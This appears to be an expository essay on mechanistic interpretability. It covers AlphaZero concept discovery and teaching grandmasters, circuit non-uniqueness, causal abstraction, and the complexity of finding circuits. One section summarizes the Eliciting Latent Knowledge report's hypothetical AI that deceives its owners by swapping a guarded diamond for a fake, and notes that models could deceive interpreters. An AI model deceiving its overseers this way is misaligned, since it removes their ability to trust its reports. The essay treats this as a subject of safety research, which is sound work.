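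It is unclear whether anyone can produce a full account. Even Gao and colleagues, who are optimistic, concede that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description. In the year after Nanda's announcement, parameter decomposition advanced from toy networks to a small language model, and then to parts of one with eight billion weights. This may have been faster than he expected, but even the model with 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, still has no complete explanation.

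## Teaching grandmasters ideas taken from a chess program

Most features that researchers have identified in neural networks represent things people already know, such as curves, wheels and Texas. A network that does something better than any person may also contain ideas that people lack. Chess is a good place to look for them, because people have studied it for centuries and programs have long beaten the best players. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new ideas in the chess program AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

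Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses these suggestions to explore possible continuations. AlphaZero trained without human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could calculate many human chess concepts from the network's activations. Schut's team therefore had to separate the ideas found only in AlphaZero from those people already had.

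### From lines of play to a direction

The team treated a concept as a direction in the activations of one layer. To find one, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred in some position with a worse one that it had also considered. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that scores the preferred line at least as high at every step:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the layer's activations at the same step of the better and the worse line, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activations (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 2) along the better line, and (2, 1, 1) and then (4, 2, 3) along the worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give the better line scores of 5 and 6, and the worse line scores of 1 and 2. The method favours weights that are mostly zero and compares the better line with worse ones that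 branch off later, which rules out some sets of weights that fit by accident.

A direction that fits one position may not apply to others, so the team tested whether another network could learn from it. They collected other positions where the direction also separates the better line from the worse. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate directions. Many candidates stood for familiar ideas or fitted only a single position, so that figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable.

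The last filter tested for novelty. The team recorded the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games, then tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns in either set. If the second neuron in the example were always inactive in human games, no combination of patterns from those games could produce (0, 1, 0). They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns always rebuilt it better, which removed 27.1% of the remaining directions. Of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both filters. Passing doesn't prove that no player ever had the idea, and Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to known ones.

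### The grandmasters' scores

All four players had held world championship titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The team randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or last round. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
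|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because changes in whole puzzles that fit these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain is still unlikely to be pure chance (p is about .02 at best), but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error implies.

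More seriously, the paper describes no control group. After a dozen puzzles with strange solutions, a player may simply start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but argue that champions look for non-obvious moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept. The scores may also understate what the players saw. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

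The experiment with the student network did have a control, in which the student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Training on a concept's positions worked better, even when the test used random positions. The network evidently learned more than the concept from the concept positions, and the grandmasters may have too. A second group of players who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped settle this. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a stricter design for teaching two basic tactics, forks and pins. Some learners get useful explanations of the recommended moves, some get none, and some get placebo explanations.

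### What the players learned

The team didn't tell the grandmasters what any concept was or which puzzles shared one. The method produces a direction and a set of positions that fit it, but no description. The team taught by example partly because chess coaches teach with themed puzzles, and partly to avoid the risk of a bad explanation.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, though the detour seems to waste a move. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a bad trade. This trade leaves White better off if the pawn has advanced, but losing if it hasn't.

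In a second puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn near its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, often by improving the placement of pieces. They acknowledge that this description may miss some of the concept's depth, and that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The one player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

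A reader who knows what "triadic" means can decide whether any number is triadic and say why. Neither the grandmasters nor the researchers could do that with this concept. At most, the scores show that players could predict AlphaZero's choice in new cases more often. Players could also explain individual moves once they had seen the continuation, as when one noted that the quiet queen move stops a knight and protects a pawn. But someone can explain four solutions separately without having an idea that unites them.

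Chess players may only need to learn to recognize positions where an idea works, since experts already find it hard to state much of what they know. To test whether the players had learned more than this, the researchers could have included similar-looking positions where the idea fails, and asked the players to identify them and explain their choices.

### Definitions that a program can check

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) instead starts from definitions of chess ideas, which a language model proposes as short programs. Each program returns "true" or "false" for any position, depending on whether, for example, the player to move is ahead in material. Another program tests each idea on 200,000 positions and keeps it if it is true more often in winning positions than in losing ones, by more than one percentage point. To explain why a strong chess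 program prefers one move to another, the method picks ideas that tend to hold after the better move but not after the worse one.

The test uses positions that the language model hasn't seen. Some follow the better move, some follow the worse one, and some follow the better move and then a mistake that loses the advantage. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the first two kinds, but it is still true after the mistake, so it can't be why one side stood better. An idea's score is its accuracy on the kind of position where it is least accurate. The best language model averaged 29.6% with this method and 3.1% when the researchers simply asked it for explanations. Tossing a coin for each position would average about 35%. The comparison with coin tossing is a little unfair, because an idea tends to give the same answer on similar boards, which greatly lowers its score. Still, the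 definitions clearly miss most of what makes the moves good.

Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred those from the new method in 60% of 232 choices, with a margin of error that includes 50%. Nobody tested whether the players played better after reading the explanations.

Definitions of this kind are clear but leave a lot out, while AlphaZero's continuations show every move without explaining the idea behind them. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which high-level concepts are easier to interpret but lack detail about which moves to play. It proposes judging a description by how well a player can follow the strategy. Showing more moves would not help most people. According to *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025), the sequences that chess programs recommend often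 exceed what players, especially non-experts, can take in.

### Learning by watching a machine

A larger experiment, with a control group, shows that people can learn a machine's idea from examples and then put it into words. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations*, recruited 1,155 people for a game in which players make ten moves along links that add or subtract points. Players who always take the largest immediate gain can earn up to 2,000 points. Players who accept three losses of 50 can reach links worth 400 each and earn up to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.

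The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first eight players were programs that had learned the better strategy. People in later generations chose someone from the previous generation, watched and copied that player's moves on four networks of links, and then had to solve new networks. In the populations without programs, one person out of 600 discovered the better strategy. In all 15 populations with programs, people learned it from the programs, and nine of those populations kept it to the end. About 30% to 50% of the people in these populations described the strategy in writing, although nobody had explained it to them.

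This idea can be stated in one sentence, "accept losses early", while AlphaZero's concepts apparently can't. In pilot studies, Brinkmann and colleagues also tried strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves, but people could not learn them well enough to pass them on.

Go offers evidence from outside the laboratory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study which found that human play improved after AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat a champion in 2016. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examined professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another. It found that since 2016 professionals have left more of these connected areas unsettled, as the best programs do.

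The paper's title claims more than that. The rise began around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker, and there is no comparison group of professionals who didn't train with AI. Humans also make errors more often as fights accumulate in balanced positions, while programs' error rates seem to stay low. Players may have copied the programs' habit of leaving fights open without becoming as good at handling them.

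### Can teaching keep up with training?

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center, gives a general reason to expect that people will fall behind. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond while its owners watch through a camera. The system might find a way to replace the diamond with a fake that looks real on camera. The owners would like to train it to report such tricks, but they can supply correct answers only for the tricks they understand. One proposal is to have AI assistants teach people more science until they understand the other tricks too.

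Christiano and colleagues find a problem even when they assume that the assistants are capable and honest. Training changes a network in whatever way improves its predictions, while people extend their knowledge through steps they can follow, such as arguments and experiments. The two processes may not reach the same knowledge with the same resources. A future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost far less to train than a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. Developers would then have an incentive to use the system that nobody understands.

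This argument is about what could happen, since the report looks for worst cases. The report concedes that somebody might show that groups of people can learn anything that training can find. It also offers the counterargument that people don't have to rediscover what a network knows, because they can examine the finished network. For example, if aliens gave us the program that runs our universe, we might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years, even if discovering its rules ourselves would have taken tens of thousands.

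The chess study gives this reply some support. The student network learned far faster from a teacher's examples than AlphaZero had from self-play. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it played a concept's positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps. But the student was an earlier version of its teacher and presumably represented chess in much the same way, whereas people don't. The grandmasters also saw only concepts that had passed the teachability test, so their results can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people are unable to learn.

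Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with their reply, because nobody has described how people would recognize the right match for every possible network. A network might contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "diamond". Chess offers signs of such a drift away from human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a grandmaster-level chess network. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones.

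Another reply is that the model itself could do the teaching. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical version of AlphaZero that can hold a conversation. It would name new concepts, choose puzzles just beyond the player's ability and answer questions, none of which was available to the grandmasters. Kim and colleagues report no experiment, and they concede that a conversation could miss important behaviour in a model that deceives its users.

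The owners of the diamond may not need to understand the trick. If they ask whether the diamond is still there and get an honest "no", they know enough to reject the plan. Training a system to give that answer is hard. Whenever the owners are right, a system that reports what it knows gives the same answers as one that reports what they would believe, so people can't tell the two apart using examples they have labelled correctly.

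## Whether a network has one correct breakdown into parts

Two systems that always give the same answers can work differently inside. For example, a circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs A and B is 1 can be built in at least two ways. One design has a gate for "at least one" and a gate for "both", and outputs 1 if "at least one" is 1 and "both" is 0. Another has gates for "A only" and "B only", and outputs 1 if either is 1.

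| A | B | At least one | Both | A only | B only | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher explaining "exactly one" can choose whichever design is easier to follow. Someone studying a neural network hopes to find the design that the network uses, which assumes that there is one.

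### Testing an account by changing a part

Suppose a small network computes "exactly one" with two neurons, u and v, and answers "yes" if u − v is positive:

u = 3A + 2B
v = max(0, 4A + 5B − 4)

| A | B | u | v | u − v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Someone who watches the neurons may notice that u is at least 2 whenever A or B is true, and that v is above 1 only when both are. They might conclude that the network checks for "at least one, but not both". But u is also at least 3 exactly when A is true, and v is at least 1 exactly when B is true, so perhaps the network reads A from u and B from v, then checks whether they differ. Both explanations fit every activation on every input.

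The two accounts make different predictions when we change a neuron's activation. When only B is true, u is 2 and v is 1. If we replace u with 0, its activation when neither is true, u − v becomes −1 and the network answers "no". The first account, "at least one, but not both", predicts this because "at least one" is now false. The second, "A and B differ", predicts "yes" because A is still false and B is still true. Taking u from any of the four inputs and v from any of the four gives 16 combinations. The first account predicts the network's answer in all 16, and the second gets seven wrong.

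Researchers call this standard causal abstraction. An account is correct if changing a part in the account has the same result as changing the matching part of the network:

account(x, part set to its value on x′) = network(x, matching neurons set to their activations on x′)

This has to hold for every pair of inputs x and x′, and for changes to several parts at once. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) base their version on a definition from Beckers and Halpern (2019). Lindsey and colleagues ran the same kind of test when they swapped "Texas" for "California" inside a language model, but only on a few prompts.

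### Several circuits for one behaviour

In a tiny network, researchers can try every candidate explanation. Méloux and colleagues did this for small networks trained on toy tasks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They found that explanations are generally not unique, according to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026). Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds that several ways of matching an explanation to the network could also meet current standards at the same time.

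Several circuits need not be a deep problem. A network might contain both designs for "exactly one" and add their results, so that either works if the other is removed. Someone who had found only one would have an incomplete account, and could correct it by adding the other. Rival interpretations of the same neurons are more troubling, because "at least one, but not both" and "A and B differ" cannot both describe what u and v do.

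Yavuz looked for alternatives in language models with roughly one to two billion weights. The work follows a demonstration by Goodfire, which used a question that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a larger model, and its answer changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions, chose 12 neurons for each, and replaced their activations with the ones they had on a question about the first step alone. This usually made the model rank the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", above the final one.

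Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. On the Lion King question, as few as four, seven or eight neurons were enough, depending on the model. Among the questions where all 12 neurons together changed the preferred answer, some had two groups with no neuron in common that could each change it. This was true of 3 of 10 questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third.

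These groups are probably not different algorithms. The neurons' effects mostly add up, so when a model scores "Scar" only slightly above other answers, any of several small groups of neurons can be enough to decide the answer. Separate groups were more common when the model was less confident (13 of 15 questions, compared with 4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

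Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that the choice of intervention matters. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model's preference depended partly on the neurons being active, but there was no sign that they held information about any particular capital.

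Bayat Makou and colleagues found many circuits that seem to share one mechanism. They studied a task in which a model repeats a sequence of tokens it has already seen, and found the circuits with a program that removes connections with little effect on the output. They varied how common the tokens were and ran the program three times for each setting in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed, and those for rare tokens were larger. On their own, these differences would suggest that the models copy rare and common tokens differently.

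However, connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most settings achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests told the rules apart. The differences between the 75 circuits therefore probably came from the search program, which has to choose between interchangeable connections. The study treated whole components of the model as units, so it could have missed differences between features inside them.

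### Mappings that do the network's work

Requiring each part of an explanation to match a single neuron is often too strict, because superposition spreads features over many neurons. Researchers therefore allow a mapping that first transforms a layer's activations, usually into weighted sums. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be.

The network with u and v shows the danger. Its four inputs produce four different pairs of activations: (0, 0), (2, 1), (3, 0) and (5, 5). A mapping can list which input produced each pair. To "make A true" when only B is true, it looks up (2, 1), finds "A false, B true", changes this to "A true, B true", and loads (5, 5) into the network. The network then outputs "no", as "A and B differ" predicts. With this mapping, the account that got seven cases wrong gets all 16 right, even though the network hasn't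 changed, because the mapping now keeps track of A and B.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under a few assumptions, if a network and an algorithm solve the same task, some mapping makes the algorithm pass the test. The main assumptions are that different inputs leave different activations in every layer, and that every answer can be reached from some activations in each layer. The network also needs enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps, and the possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models. If so, we learn nothing about how a network works when an algorithm passes the test with an unrestricted mapping.

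Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. In one task, a language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The account they tested has one intermediate part, which records the order of the names. When the mapping was itself a neural network, the account passed every test, even in models whose weights were still random. Those models can't do the task, so the account can't correctly describe how they do it.

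The mapping failed on names that had not appeared in its training. This suggests that it had partly memorized the training names, and that testing on new kinds of input can expose some false accounts. But the mapping worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test on unseen examples would not have revealed the failure.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons, but 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, too many to test one by one. A clever method might avoid testing them all. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how much such a method could help.

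They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that, on its own, gives the network's answer to one particular input. No known method solves every problem of this kind in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Requiring the circuit to match the network on all inputs makes the problem harder. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest is acceptable. Counting the circuits is also intractable, so researchers who have found one can't expect to have a general method for counting the alternatives.

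These results concern the worst case, and trained networks might be easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests they aren't, but note that the problem for a single input can be translated into a standard logic problem, for which good practical programs exist.

A quick method can find something weaker, a circuit with at least one part that it can't do without. The other parts may be superfluous. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the difference with a system of six parts. Its output is 1 when an odd number of these parts are 1:

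B, A, A, "A and B differ", "A and B differ", 0

The output always equals B, because the duplicates cancel and the last part does nothing, so the first part alone would be enough. But a program that removes one part at a time, and undoes any removal that changes an answer, can remove only the 0. Removing a single A leaves the other A with nothing to cancel it. The program stops with five parts that all look essential.

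A more thorough search might stop at a circuit with two parts, A and "A and B differ". Neither can be removed, yet this circuit is twice as large as the smallest and suggests that the system computes B indirectly. By this stricter standard, the six parts contain five circuits that can't be shrunk further by removing parts, and only one of them is the smallest.

### Three ways to choose between accounts

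One response is to restrict the mappings. A mapping that can only form weighted sums of activations can't hide a lookup table like the one above. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested on the sentences about Juana and Kristi, such a mapping did well only after the model had begun to learn the task, as a useful test should. But they admit that they can't formally justify preferring weighted sums, and there is evidence that networks represent some concepts in other ways. They recommend the restriction only when there is reason to think it suits the features being studied.

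A restriction is then an assumption about the network, and readers need to know about it. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers should state such assumptions whenever they make causal claims. For causal abstraction, one important assumption is that the network and the account still match after an intervention.

Another reply is to prefer the shortest account that is faithful to the network. This rules out many needlessly complicated explanations, including lookup tables for large networks. But an account's length depends on which operations count as single parts. With gates for "and", "or" and "not", the design for "exactly one" that uses "at least one" and "both" needs four gates, and the design that uses "A only" and "B only" needs five. If there is also a gate for "this but not that", each design needs three. A short account must also still pass the test. If a chip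 contains the gates for "A only" and "B only", an account in terms of "both" is wrong about that chip.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a network must have one correct decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. The paper argues that the best way to divide a network may similarly depend on whether someone wants to control its answers, predict how it handles new inputs or detect deception. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, divide activations into more or fewer features depending on their settings, which seems like a defect only if one expects a single correct list.

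This argument is convincing when the accounts are compatible. An engineer can correctly describe an adder as 68 gates or as "A + B". Simon's nearly decomposable systems also have parts within parts. But "at least one, but not both" and "A and B differ" make opposite predictions about the same change to the same neuron, so they can't both be correct, whatever purpose each serves. The clock and pizza procedures for modular addition conflict in the same way, because they predict different scores.

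### Explanations of parts that must add up

Causal abstraction is a yes-or-no test of an explanation that somebody has already proposed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to compare explanations that are partly right. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that starts from the network's parts and measures both how faithful and how long an explanation is.

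The framework describes a network by a wiring diagram, which shows how the parts connect, and by the function that each part computes. People can explain a part by its place in the diagram or by what it does, and the framework requires the two explanations to agree. Otherwise a researcher could label a part "wheel detector" because of where it sits, without checking that it responds to wheels.

Besides agreement, the framework requires that someone who has only the explanation can work out what each part computes, to within a chosen error. Otherwise, one could truthfully explain every part as "a mathematical function". If the error is zero, the explanations of the parts combine into a correct explanation of the whole. The two gates and the rule for combining them explain "exactly one" in this way.

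Small errors in the parts can still combine into a large one, which was also a problem for compact proofs. Gauderis and colleagues suggest that researchers who rewrite a network in terms of simpler parts should limit the error of the whole as well as the error of each part.

Suppose a network names an animal and its colour. A single table for ten animals in eight colours has 80 entries, while separate tables for animals and colours have 18 in total. The two tables do the same job and are shorter to describe. Gauderis and colleagues divide the length of an explanation into two costs:

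total = cost of describing the wiring and the parts + cost of relating the parts to human concepts

They prove that this total is at least as large as the length of the explanation's shortest possible description. The total therefore gives researchers an upper limit on that length, and a program can reduce the first term automatically. They also prove that rewriting a network does not increase the total if and only if it reduces the first term by at least as much as it increases the second. This follows almost immediately from defining the total as a sum, but it shows that a program that only compressed the network could overlook an increase in the second term.

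In the earlier adder, for example, four NAND gates compute "exactly one". The design that uses "at least one" and "both" also needs four gates when it is built from "and", "or" and "not". The NAND version is simpler to specify, because all its gates are of one kind. Most people would find it much harder to understand, because its intermediate results don't correspond to anything they would naturally say about A and B.

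The framework can't measure that difficulty without some information about people. Gauderis and colleagues connect compression to understanding by conjecturing, roughly, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned to explain things, at least up to some level of complexity. They call this the weak principle of explanatory optimism. If they are right, the regularities that remain after compression should often be ones that people recognize. A program can also favour properties that tend to make parts readable, such as having few connections. If it ranks versions of the network just as people would, every successful compression improves the explanation, but somebody must already know what people find easy.

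The proofs don't depend on the conjecture, and the paper doesn't test it on people. The paper cites a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be split into parts that each depend on only a few inputs, with the number of parts growing only polynomially. The theorem makes it more plausible that simple parts exist, but it doesn't show that a trained network uses them, and a polynomial number of parts can still be in the billions.
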